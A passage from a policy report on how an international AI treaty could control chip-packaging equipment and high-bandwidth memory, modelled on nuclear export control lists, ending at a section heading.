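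Placement accuracy = |mean error| + 3 × standard deviation

For a similar reason, the test uses the speed at which the bonder is most accurate. Bonders tend to be less accurate when they work faster, so a maker could otherwise avoid the control by running the test at full speed and telling the customer to slow the machine down. The NSG's test for machine tools likewise requires the builder to include the corrections that will be exported with the machine.

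The first exclusion in Note 2 exempts most machines for optical lasers, whose dies are usually far smaller than 25 square millimetres, while an HBM die is around 100. The second exclusion is for research laboratories. US entry 3B994 similarly covers only tools designed for volume production, such as those that accept a standard sealed wafer carrier.

The laboratory exemption would let through little production capacity. A hand-loaded machine that joins 10 dies an hour for 20 hours a day handles 200 dies, enough for 16 complete stacks of 12. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the machine could supply two of these accelerators a day if every bond worked. But fifty machines could supply about 100 accelerators a day, so an official should question an unusually large order.

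The opening line names three components because the NSG has never agreed on a general definition of component parts. If it left them out, a buyer could import a bond head and a positioning stage separately and then assemble the machine. Note 3 prevents a dispute over an automated production line that cleans, bonds and measures dies. Without it, an exporter could argue under the NSG's General Note 3 that the bonder was not the production line's principal element.

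### Upgrades after the sale

Bonders depend heavily on software, which reads the alignment marks and corrects for heat and vibration. A maker could sell a machine limited to an accuracy of 2.5 micrometres and later send an update that improves it to 1.5. Note 4 would require a licence for that update. A bug fix that did not improve the accuracy would not need one, as under the NSG's own rule on bug fixes.

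The US rules on this point are less uniform. Under the 2024 rule, a key that gives a customer access to hardware has the same classification as that hardware. If the hardware later requires a licence, so does a key that renews the customer's access. But the rule leaves older policies in place for keys that unlock dormant features, and these policies vary by category, according to the Federal Register notice.

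A third party could also upgrade the machine. Under the notice, a request to service such a machine is a warning sign if the altered version would normally need a licence for that country. Parties to a treaty could ask bonder makers to watch for the same warning sign, because their technicians may be the first outsiders to see the changes.

### Trying the entry on real production

A thermocompression bonder for HBM with a mean error of 0.2 micrometres and a standard deviation of 0.4 would have a placement accuracy of 0.2 + 3 × 0.4, or 1.4 micrometres, so the entry would cover it as intended.

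Suppose another HBM factory uses mass reflow. Its placement machine has a mean error of 0.5 micrometres and a standard deviation of 0.9, which gives 3.2, and it never heats the dies to 250 degrees. The machine meets neither of the entry's conditions, so it is not controlled, even though the factory's stacks may be just as good. Raising the limit to 4 micrometres and dropping the temperature condition would cover the machine, but officials would then have to license many ordinary machines that assemble phone and car chips.

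A buyer could also choose a thermocompression bonder slightly outside the limit, as Iran did with other industrial goods. Makers could easily produce one with an accuracy of 2.1 micrometres, which would be unlisted and could probably still build HBM, perhaps with a few more defects.

The civilian test case is a hybrid bonder that attaches memory to gaming processors. With a mean error of 0.03 micrometres and a standard deviation of 0.04, its accuracy is 0.15 micrometres, so the entry covers it. This is a false positive if the aim is to find machines that are making HBM, but correct if the aim is to find machines that could make it, because the owner could adapt the bonder to memory stacks with new fixtures and settings.

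An additional condition could reduce false positives. For instance, the entry could cover only bonders that can stack eight or more dies, since a gaming processor needs far fewer. But how many dies a bonder can stack depends largely on its software and the height its head can reach. A maker could limit both for civil customers, and the control's effectiveness would then depend on how hard those limits were to remove.

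### Tooling made only for HBM

None of these machines is specific enough to HBM to belong on a treaty's equivalent of the Trigger List. A maker can sell a bonder as an HBM model, with a head of the right size and settings for tall stacks, and an official could call that version "prepared" for HBM. But a buyer could avoid the label by ordering the general-purpose version and changing the head, much as the operator of an enrichment plant can order industrial frequency changers.

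The fixtures are better candidates. An HBM factory needs several that match the layout of a particular product:

- photomasks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print the base die and the TSV layer;
- probe cards, whose fine contacts touch a die's test points before stacking;
- test sockets, which hold and connect a finished stack;
- bond-head tips shaped for the die.

Photomasks and probe cards fit the "especially designed or prepared" test best. An expert can check them against the layout of an HBM die, and neither would be much use for another product. The US list already controls masks for other chips this way, through entry 3B001.g, which covers masks designed for integrated circuits in entry 3A001. HBM is in 3A090, so 3B001.g does not cover HBM masks, but a treaty could add them in one line.

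Test equipment has a similar gap. Entry 3B992 controls many chip testers for anti-terrorism reasons, but its paragraph on functional testers exempts those specially designed for memory. A general memory tester would be too widely used for the top tier, but a socket or probe card made for HBM could qualify.

Bond-head tips are less useful to control. A tip is a small, flat plate with suction holes, and a good workshop could copy one. But the quantity ordered could be a clue, as with simple centrifuge parts. An order for hundreds of HBM-sized tips from a company that has declared no HBM production would be suspicious, though the company could avoid ordering them by making them domestically.

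## What obligations could an AI treaty attach to listed packaging items?

A list has no effect until a treaty attaches duties to the items on it. Published proposals for AI treaties contain many suitable duties, such as keeping production records and allowing factory inspections. None of the proposals appears to borrow the NSG's two lists directly or to apply its "especially designed or prepared" test to packaging items. A workable scheme would have to combine these duties with the NSG's way of sorting goods.

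### What published proposals would require

The most detailed rules are in Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. A technical body would monitor production and track each new AI chip until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also cap annual production so that no country built up enough capacity to race ahead after withdrawing from the treaty.

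The draft would normally allow sales of AI chips between parties, but would require the council's consensus for each transfer of equipment for making them. According to the treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, AI chips stay useful for only a few years, while a production line can supply new ones for much longer. A country could join the treaty, import a production line and then leave.

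Packaging tools fit awkwardly into this arrangement. Parties could freely trade equipment for making advanced chips that are not AI chips, and an annex that has yet to be written would list the equipment in each group. A bonder that assembles gaming processors could need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, or no consent at all. A middle category with lighter conditions, like the Dual-Use List, would avoid having to choose between these two extremes.

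*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest equivalent to an NSG-style list, a register of critical chipmaking goods that includes hybrid bonders and equipment for producing HBM and CoWoS packages. Companies would declare these goods and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers, and a company whose inventory did not match its records could lose access to registered goods. The register's three tiers reflect a product's place in manufacturing, and the same duties apply to all of them. The register has no technical thresholds, so officials would have to decide which etchers count as equipment for producing HBM.

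Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the main condition on the importing country. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international agency. This condition resembles the NSG's full-scope rule. Members would start with a registry of uniquely numbered chips and later add chain-of-custody records and random audits. Belfield points out that each of the NSG's dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. That gives AI suppliers more leverage, at least for now.

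Other researchers have focused on what inspectors could check. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a factory's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on factory output, as well as shutdowns that other countries could confirm from satellite images or electricity use.

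Equipment gets less attention than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six included chip production tracking, three included factory inspections and two included export controls on factory equipment. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification system.

### A scheme with three tiers

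The scheme in the table is illustrative, and no government or researcher has proposed it. It assumes that the main chipmaking countries have joined the treaty and that a technical body like the one in MIRI's draft employs the inspectors.

| | Accelerator-specific products | Listed tools | Unlisted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | HBM stacks, their base dies, interposers made for HBM | TSV etchers, thermocompression bonders, hybrid bonders | grinders, polishers, ordinary placement machines |
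| Who reports | the maker and the site that receives them | the toolmaker and the owner | the seller, if it knows or suspects a forbidden use |
| Condition of delivery | the receiving site is monitored | end-user statement, declared location, right to visit | licence if the tool may be for undeclared production |
| Main check | HBM received against accelerators shipped | number of tools and their throughput | purchases against declared production |
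| After a refusal or discrepancy | deliveries stop or continue under supervision | other suppliers wait; servicing stops if a tool is missing | governments share the refusal and can ask for an inspection |

These duties would apply to domestic sales as well as exports. The NSG's rules cover only exports, so a treaty that copied them directly would miss the bonders that SK hynix buys from other South Korean companies. For items in the first two tiers, sales to countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial, as sales of AI chips and the equipment used to make them do in MIRI's draft.

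Each country would also declare the listed items it already had when it joined. Inspectors could compare the declared tools with the toolmakers' sales records, which should be manageable while only a handful of companies make bonders for HBM.

### HBM and other accelerator-specific products

HBM makers ship too often for officials to approve every delivery. The technical body could instead approve packaging sites in advance and let HBM makers deliver to them after giving notice. To qualify, a site would have to keep the required records and admit inspectors, and its government would have to accept monitoring at every other site in the country that handles HBM. This last condition follows the NSG's full-scope rule. Without it, a country could admit inspectors to one packaging plant while running another unmonitored.

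The HBM maker would report how many stacks it made, scrapped, stored and shipped each month, and the packaging site would confirm each delivery. Customs records would provide a third source. The United States already has a separate licence code for shipments under its HBM exception, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, a notice to exporters. If every party used such a code, the technical body could search customs records for shipments that neither company had reported.

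Each stack would need a serial number that test equipment can read electronically, because a printed mark may not be visible after packaging. Serial numbers reveal substitutions that a count would miss, such as when a site diverts new stacks and replaces them with old ones salvaged from discarded accelerators.

Inspectors would not have to check every stack. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes inspections in which the inspector chooses chips at random from the declared inventory and asks the operator to produce them. Suppose a warehouse reports 5,000 stacks but 100 of them, or 2 percent, are missing. The chance that a random sample of 150 includes at least one missing stack is about:

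1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The HBM factory could make unreported stacks, so it needs its own check. Every stack has one base die, so a factory that receives 100,000 base dies can make no more than 100,000 stacks. Counting base dies is strongest as a check when another company makes them, as TSMC does for SK hynix's HBM4. If the HBM maker produces its own, inspectors would have to monitor that production line too.

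### Reconciling one packaging site's HBM

Suppose a packaging site makes one accelerator model, which uses eight HBM stacks. The figures below cover one quarter. Stock includes stacks in unfinished packages and in finished accelerators still at the site.

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the quarter | 4,000 |
| Received from HBM makers | + 100,000 |
| Stock at the end of the quarter | − 6,000 |
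| Returned to HBM makers | − 500 |
| Scrapped before packaging | − 700 |
| **Should be in shipped or scrapped packages** | **96,800** |
| In 11,600 accelerators shipped | − 92,800 |
| In 420 packages scrapped | − 3,360 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **640** |

The missing stacks are 0.64 percent of the quarter's deliveries, which would be within the 1 percent discrepancy allowed under the US exception for older HBM. But they are enough for 80 accelerators. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. If each of these accelerators matched an H100, the missing stacks could supply five clusters of 16.

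A percentage allowance is therefore a poor choice for a large site. At 1 percent, this site could lose 1,000 stacks every quarter, enough for 500 accelerators a year, without explaining the loss. Stacks are separate objects that a site can count exactly, so the treaty could require the site to explain each missing serial number and allow a few days to correct clerical errors.

Serial numbers would also help inspectors investigate. If most of the missing stacks came from one delivery, inspectors would start with that delivery's records. If they found 480 of the 640 missing stacks in a mislabelled container, the other 160 could still supply 20 accelerators, so the site would file a discrepancy report. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already requires such a report under its HBM exception, including the shipment date, the quantities exported and returned, the packaging site, the end use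 and the steps taken to resolve the problem.

Wasil and colleagues suggest making responses proportionate to the violation. Stopping all deliveries would be severe for a first loss of 160 stacks at a site that makes about 12,000 accelerators a quarter. The technical body could instead let deliveries continue with inspectors permanently on site, and halt them if the site refused access or lost more stacks. A site that repeatedly failed to account for its HBM would lose its approval.

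The site could cheat more easily by labeling working accelerators as scrap. It scrapped 3.5 percent of its packages, and adding 100 working ones would raise the rate to 4.3 percent, which might look like an ordinary bad quarter. To prevent this, the site would keep scrapped packages until an inspector had read their serial numbers and watched their destruction. The inspector would not need to know whether a package had really failed, since any working ones would be destroyed too.

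The accounts show only where the memory went. Whether the finished accelerators do permitted computing is a separate problem.

### Listed tools

The buyer of a listed bonder or etcher would state what it planned to make, roughly how much, and at which address. It would promise to give notice before moving, selling or upgrading the machine. Some US chip exports already involve longer statements. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the requirements for end users of certain AI chips cover physical security, the screening of remote customers and confirmation that the chips are not for military use.

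Critics can fairly object that a dishonest buyer will sign whatever assurance is required. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues for controlling lithography machines by what they can produce instead of what buyers declare, and for a presumption of denial on export licenses for all of China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly notes that US chip controls assume someone can verify the end use after a sale but provide no way to do it.

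A treaty could respond to both objections by defining tools by capability and giving inspectors the right to visit them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes three checks on chips that would also suit tools: whether the item is still where it should be, whether the user is legitimate, and whether the use is permitted. The US government, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks. Under a treaty, accredited auditors could handle routine visits, and the technical body's inspectors could handle suspicious cases.

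The location check is the simplest. An inspector would count the tools, read their serial numbers and check the seals that show whether anyone has moved or opened a tool. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted in MIRI's draft.

Checking use is harder, but the number of tools at least sets an upper limit on production:

Maximum stacks = bonders × dies per hour × operating hours ÷ dies per stack

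Suppose an HBM factory has 20 bonders that each place 400 dies an hour, and that it runs them 20 hours a day for 90 days. If each stack has 12 memory dies, the factory can make at most:

20 × 400 × 1,800 ÷ 12 = 1,200,000 stacks

If the factory reports 900,000 stacks, the report is plausible, but the bonders could have made another 300,000. Maintenance, product changes and failed bonds would normally use up some of that spare capacity. Inspectors could narrow the gap with sealed counters on the bonders, similar to the meters Baker proposed for chipmaking machines. The bonders' capacity limit is more useful for detecting large false reports. For example, a factory that reported 1.5 million stacks from these 20 bonders would almost certainly have others it had not declared.

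The toolmaker's government would decide whether to license each sale, and it would notify the others if it refused. A treaty could go further than the NSG's consultation rule and make other suppliers wait, perhaps for 60 days, while the technical body reviewed the case. Requiring the Executive Council's consensus for every bonder, as MIRI's draft might, would give more protection but let either the United States or China block orders from ordinary phone-chip packagers. A reasonable compromise would be to require consensus only for complete HBM production lines and for the first listed tools sent to a country that has never made HBM.

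If a tool disappeared or its owner refused a visit, the toolmaker would stop servicing the owner's other machines and stop supplying parts and software. This could work because bonders need regular maintenance. The American Enterprise Institute proposes similar restrictions on servicing lithography machines already in China. The missing tool might keep working for some time, so inspectors would also need the right to search for it.

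### Unlisted tools

A secret HBM line would also need unlisted tools, and it could avoid listed bonders by using mass reflow. The catch-all would require a licence for any tool the seller knew or suspected was for undeclared production of HBM or accelerators. This test would be easier to apply than one based on whether the tool was meant for forbidden AI work, since a seller can at least ask whether the buyer's factory is among those declared.

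A single order for a grinder would rarely look suspicious. A company with no declared HBM production that ordered a grinder, temporary bonding equipment and HBM probe cards would deserve questions. Each order might go to a different seller, so no seller would see all three. Governments would have to share suspicious orders with the technical body, which could put them together and request a visit at short notice.

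The treaty should also require governments to tell each other about every export they refuse under the catch-all, which the NSG only encourages. Each notice would have to describe the tool and the reason for suspicion in some detail, because other governments would have no list entry to identify the tool by.

The catch-all would be most reliable at declared sites. An HBM factory would have to declare all its production equipment, listed or not, similar to the factory declarations under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors would then know about any mass-reflow machines there and could count them when estimating the factory's maximum output. At a secret site, inspectors would depend on sellers who become suspicious, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

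### Protecting commercial secrets

The reconciliation depends on scrap figures, which companies guard closely because they reveal manufacturing costs. Delivery records could show how many accelerators a designer planned to sell. TSMC packages chips for competing designers, so a leak could harm both TSMC and its customers.

Belfield recalls that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. HBM makers and packaging companies would probably object to inspections for the same reason, especially if the inspectors came from a country with competing firms.

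A treaty could reduce the risk by limiting what inspectors see and take away:

- Inspectors would do the reconciliation on the site's own premises and report only the missing serial numbers and whether the accounts balanced.
- The site would deposit encrypted records every day, and inspectors would open only those for the days they chose to check. The site could not rewrite the records once it knew which days those were.
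- Inspectors would read serial numbers and machine counters but would have no access to chip layouts, bonding temperatures or other process settings.

Wasil and colleagues suggest limited access of this kind for AI inspections in general. But other governments would receive little more than the inspectors' conclusion. If the United States doubted a finding about a Chinese factory, it could not recalculate the result itself. Teams with inspectors from both countries might help, although China would then worry more about espionage.

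### The cost to ordinary packaging firms

Inspections would probably not be the main expense. Suppose the treaty required monthly visits to 60 HBM factories and packaging sites, and visits to a fifth of 1,000 other owners of listed tools each year. Inspectors would make 920 visits a year. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to figures Baker used to compare the costs of nuclear and AI inspections.

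Paperwork requirements could affect far more companies. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, US rules introduced in January 2025 require additional statements about all logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced processes, including chips that are not controlled. Chip designers and packaging companies must also undergo vetting. The law firm WSGR describes one route in which the designer completes a form about its end users and the chip factory passes it to the government. A company that makes only car or phone chips may have to do much of this just to show that the rules on AI chips do not apply to it.

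The three tiers would narrow the burden, because only sites that handled HBM or other accelerator-specific products would have to account for individual items. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that roughly 1 in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so most packaging firms would have nothing to report in the top tier. A phone-chip packager with a listed bonder would file one declaration a year and accept an occasional visit, while one with only unlisted tools would have no regular duties.

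Delays could still hurt smaller firms. A packager that waited several months for a bonder might lose a contract to a competitor that already had one. Governments could give reliable buyers a licence covering several years of orders for the same site, and set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for other applications. This would leave governments less time to investigate each order, but the right to visit would partly make up for that if it were used.

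## Where does the comparison with nuclear supply break down?

AI packaging differs from nuclear supply in four ways that would matter to a treaty. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to fix through better list design.

| Difference | Best reply | Could a better list repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and bonding change faster than the NSG revises its lists | thresholds that age slowly, and amendments that one country cannot block | mostly |
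| Export lists do not reach domestic production | use the same lists for factory declarations | partly |
| Accelerators leave no forbidden material to measure | count the hardware and check the computing by other means | very little |
| The main suppliers belong to rival camps | duties that bind both sides equally | no |

### Memory changes faster than the lists

The NSG began its last fundamental review at a 2010 meeting in Christchurch and finished it three years later in Prague. Each of the 54 amendments needed the agreement of every member. The group's technical experts now meet only when asked. According to the NSG, the pandemic prevented the 2020 annual plenary, and the next one took place in June 2021.

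That pace is tolerable for gas centrifuges, whose basic design is more than 60 years old, but HBM changes much faster. The NSG raised its diameter limit for centrifuge rotors in the 2013 review and did not extend the change to composite tubes until 2023. SK hynix made its first HBM chip in December 2013, and by 2023 manufacturers were selling the fourth generation. If a suppliers' group had started a three-year review of HBM in 2023, HBM4, two generations later, would have been on sale by the time the review finished.

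Other export control groups are no quicker. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, can take up to three years to add an item even in favourable conditions, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. Members usually get one opportunity a year to change the list, and any member, including Russia, can block a change.

A single government can act much faster. The US Bureau of Industry and Security released its latest chip rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It applies to packaging and testing companies as well as chip factories, and it extends licence requirements for advanced computing items to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that some of the changes were generally unexpected. Few governments would accept a treaty body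 that changed its rules this quickly and unexpectedly.

Carefully chosen thresholds don't need to be updated as quickly. The US limit for HBM, 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, was below every stack in production when the bureau adopted it, and newer stacks exceed it by more. It will become outdated only if ordinary memory catches up. The fastest GDDR7 has a bandwidth density of about 1.1 in the same units, so graphics memory would have to improve by roughly 80 percent before the limit began to cover gaming cards. Manufacturers would complain well before then, so the risk of the limit becoming outdated unnoticed is fairly low.

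Entries for bonders go out of date sooner. A limit on thermocompression bonders becomes much less useful if manufacturers switch to hybrid bonding. Listing hybrid bonders early addresses that switch, which the industry already expects. Drafters cannot list joining methods that have not been invented, so the catch-all control would have to cover any other change until the next revision.

The NSG's amendment procedure can also be fixed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an executive council first reviews any proposed technical change to the annexes. If the council recommends the change, it is approved unless a party objects within 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified of the approval. If a party objects, a conference of the parties can decide the matter by a two-thirds majority. This process can take about a year, but its main advantage over the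 NSG's is that one objection cannot block a change. An AI treaty could use a similar rule, with shorter deadlines, for its list of packaging tools.

The United States and China would have to agree in advance that other countries could outvote them on what their own companies can sell, and either might refuse. As a compromise, new entries to the control lists could be provisional for a year or two, so that a country that objected could eventually remove an entry but not delay it.

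### China can make more of the equipment itself

An export list has no effect on goods that never cross a border. If a Chinese memory maker buys its etchers, polishers and bonders from Chinese companies, no foreign licensing officer sees the orders.

China has not reached that point, but it is closer than it was at the start of 2026. In February, the memory maker CXMT was making second-generation HBM. By December it was making limited quantities of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). It had sent engineering samples to two AI chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, in October.

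Three Chinese toolmakers, Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing, are moving into packaging at the same time. *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (박, 2026), a report for South Korea's Electronic Times, describes the stage each had reached by September. The stage matters because companies often announce a tool long before a factory can depend on it.

| Stage | Chinese products |
|---|---|
| In development | AMEC's deposition tool for the metal layer under the bumps |
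| Announced | Naura's wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder; Naura's plating tool for filling TSVs with copper |
| Customer testing or first use | CXMT's HBM3E samples; Naura's die-to-wafer hybrid bonder; AMEC's plasma dicer; Hwatsing's wafer-thinning tool for advanced memory |
| Limited production, or supplied to production lines | CXMT's HBM3E; some of Hwatsing's advanced polishers, on a Chinese HBM line |
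| Established product | AMEC's TSV etchers |

Only the TSV etcher is clearly past the early stages, and it is also the packaging tool that the United States controls most strictly. None of the machines is a thermocompression bonder, so foreign suppliers may still have some leverage over China's production of today's HBM, unless Chinese factories use mass reflow instead or have domestic bonders that these reports do not cover.

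The supply of hybrid bonders will probably grow, because China's largest toolmakers are buying their way into the technology, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*. US controls have made hybrid bonding more valuable by limiting these toolmakers' customers' access to the machines that make smaller transistors, which leaves denser connections between chips as one of the few ways to improve performance.

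CXMT's main weakness is yield, the share of its output that works. EconoTimes puts it at 20 to 30 percent for HBM3E, compared with roughly 70 percent at SK hynix. CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK hynix to produce the same number of working ones.

A low yield is a serious commercial problem, but a government might tolerate it. The 20 bonders in the earlier example could assemble up to 1.2 million stacks in three months. If 25 percent worked, the factory would have 300,000 good stacks, enough for 37,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. At a 70 percent yield, it could supply 105,000 accelerators. These figures assume that every failure happens during or after stacking. A factory that found bad dies before stacking them would waste less bonder time.

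The best reply to this objection is that a treaty can cover domestic activity as well as exports, with almost no change to the list itself. The three-tier scheme would do this, like the factory declarations under the Additional Protocol. Naura would report a bonder sold to CXMT, just as Hanmi would report one sold to SK hynix.

This works for declared production in countries that join the treaty, but it is much weaker against a secret factory. Britain discovered Pakistan's enrichment programme because Pakistan needed inverters from abroad, and British officials had no reason to protect its secret. If the toolmaker and the HBM factory are in the same country, one government can tell both to keep quiet. Inspectors could still compare a toolmaker's purchases of parts with the number of machines it reports, especially if some of the parts are foreign. This would become harder as domestic suppliers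 replaced foreign ones, and Kemp's research on centrifuges suggests that countries with capable engineers often manage to replace them.

### Accelerators leave no forbidden material

IAEA inspectors can measure the material they are worried about. If a plant is supposed to produce uranium enriched to 4 percent and a sample is enriched to 60 percent, the sample is evidence of a problem. The IAEA also has an agreed scale, on which 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, counts as roughly enough for one bomb.

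An accelerator can run a weather forecast in the morning and train a forbidden AI model in the afternoon, and neither job changes its HBM or its serial number. Even perfect accounts from every packaging site would show where the accelerators went but not what their owners did with them.

AI also has no stable equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium, because better algorithms reduce the number of accelerators needed for a given capability. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends updating any threshold on computing power for this reason. A limit of 16 H100s, as in MIRI's draft, might be strict when a treaty was signed and generous five years later.

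Baker nevertheless thinks the problem could become manageable. His proposal depends on mechanisms built into advanced chips that would let inspectors verify how an owner had used the chips without seeing the owner's data or code. He cites work by Yonadav Shavit that suggests this is technically feasible, although it needs more research. Governments have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

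The argument holds only if someone develops the mechanisms, makes them secure and keeps them cheap, and if ordinary chips don't offer a way around them. Baker also acknowledged in 2023 that states would probably tolerate only less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

US–Soviet missile treaties may be a better model here than safeguards on uranium. Some of those treaties required each side to declare the number, type and location of its weapons, and inspectors checked the declarations mostly by simple measurement. HBM stacks and accelerators suit this approach because they are separate objects, so 5,000 stacks in a warehouse can be counted exactly. Nuclear material in a processing plant is often a liquid or a powder, and every measurement of it has some error. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it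 to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's figure for one bomb.

Counting missiles was enough to check a limit on them because a missile has one purpose. Accelerators have many uses, so counting them is enough only if the treaty limits how many a country can have regardless of use. MIRI's draft would allow a cap on production, and packaging records could help enforce it. A treaty that allowed large numbers of accelerators but banned certain kinds of training would need something like Baker's chip mechanisms. The packaging list could then do little more than identify which chips must have them. Its rules could, for instance, allow HBM deliveries only to sites whose accelerators included the approved mechanism.

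The lack of a forbidden material to measure matters less for bonders and etchers, because the NSG already controls lathes without one. The comparison between the Dual-Use List and a list of packaging tools therefore mostly holds. The comparison between the Trigger List and HBM is much weaker, because that list's main purpose is to bring safeguards into effect.

Even in the nuclear case, being able to measure the material has not solved every problem. According to Baker, the older safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, while the stronger system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. Instruments help inspectors only after they have found the facility, and an AI treaty would face the same problem with secret data centres.

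### Packaging controls divide the main suppliers

The NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons and requires the rest never to acquire them. This unequal bargain causes resentment, but it made agreement among the great powers easier. The United States and the Soviet Union attended the first London meetings in 1975, and the United States, Russia and China belong to the NSG today. None of them wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the guidelines did not restrict their own arsenals.

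Packaging controls come mostly from the United States and aim mainly to slow China, so they divide two of the most important members of any AI treaty. The existing groups cannot easily accommodate such controls. As CSIS points out, Wassenaar's founding document rules out measures against a particular state or group of states. The United States has instead made arrangements with the Netherlands and Japan. It also claims authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chips, a category that includes practically every chip in the world.

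Allied governments can write their own control lists. The Netherlands put licence requirements on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Japan did the same for 23 types of tool. But according to CSIS, they mostly lack equivalents to the US rules that apply to all of China or to named Chinese AI and chip companies. A suppliers' group limited to US allies would have to ask its members for new laws or accept narrower controls.

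Allied governments' consent is also uncertain. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must recognise and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. Japanese policymakers worried in 2023 that restricting sales would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. Park adds that disagreements in Washington over Nvidia's sales to China make US policy look less reliable. South Korea would be the hardest member to replace, since SK hynix, Samsung and Hanmi are all Korean. Its government could reasonably ask why Hanmi should give up Chinese customers while the United States considers licences for Nvidia's H200.

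### China's draft list

China is building its own system of controls. It has passed at least five laws on economic security since 2020, according to CSIS, and can now apply export lists to particular countries and to transactions abroad. In March 2026, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a study on how to select technologies for restriction. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports that the study covers 63 technology sectors. The study is a research proposal without legal force.

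The government's own proposal followed on 16 October and would revise its catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue has two parts, a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted ones. The revision would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, exporters must register each transfer in advance, giving the recipient, destination, use and expected value. China plans to replace this requirement with restrictions.

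China's draft export controls cover packaging, but as knowledge. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the restricted part would include design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips and for 3D flash memory. The draft also covers wafer bonding as a feature of memory designs. *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) reports that exporting the bonding technology for 3D flash would need a licence. The entry is listed under AI chip design and extends to DRAM, but excludes finished chips and drives.

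HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026), a Hungarian hardware site's report, states that a design would need a licence if it uses wafer bonding, has an input/output speed of at least 1.5 gigabits per second, or stores at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. If one condition is enough, as the "or" implies, the entry covers almost every current DRAM design, including the memory dies in HBM, because nearly all modern DRAM meets the speed condition. Even HBM2 runs at 2 gigabits per second on each connection. If a design had to meet all three, the entry would exclude DRAM, which stores well under 1 gigabit per square millimetre, and cover little except bonded flash.

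On either reading, the entry covers designs, not bonding machines. Naura could sell a hybrid bonder abroad without a licence under it, but the Chinese flash maker YMTC would need one to license its designs, in which the memory cells and control circuits are made on separate wafers and then joined. DIGITIMES's *中國擬限制NAND技術出口 衝擊三星、SK海力士與長存專利合作* (2026) reports industry concern that the entry could disrupt patent agreements that Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly signed with YMTC. The notice probably omits machines deliberately, because it explicitly includes key equipment in the solar category.

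A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that the draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export does not target any country. In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the same spokesperson said that most entries have specific technical thresholds and that the ministries would remove outdated technologies promptly. Chinese companies that have chips manufactured abroad would get automatic licences. The draft resembles the Dual-Use List more than the Trigger List in form.

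China's proposed controls barely overlap with US packaging controls. The United States restricts shipments of HBM and etchers to China, while China proposes to restrict the export of designs from China. Each government has listed what it thinks the other side wants, so merging the two lists would not produce a list suitable for a treaty.

### Who would join a suppliers' group

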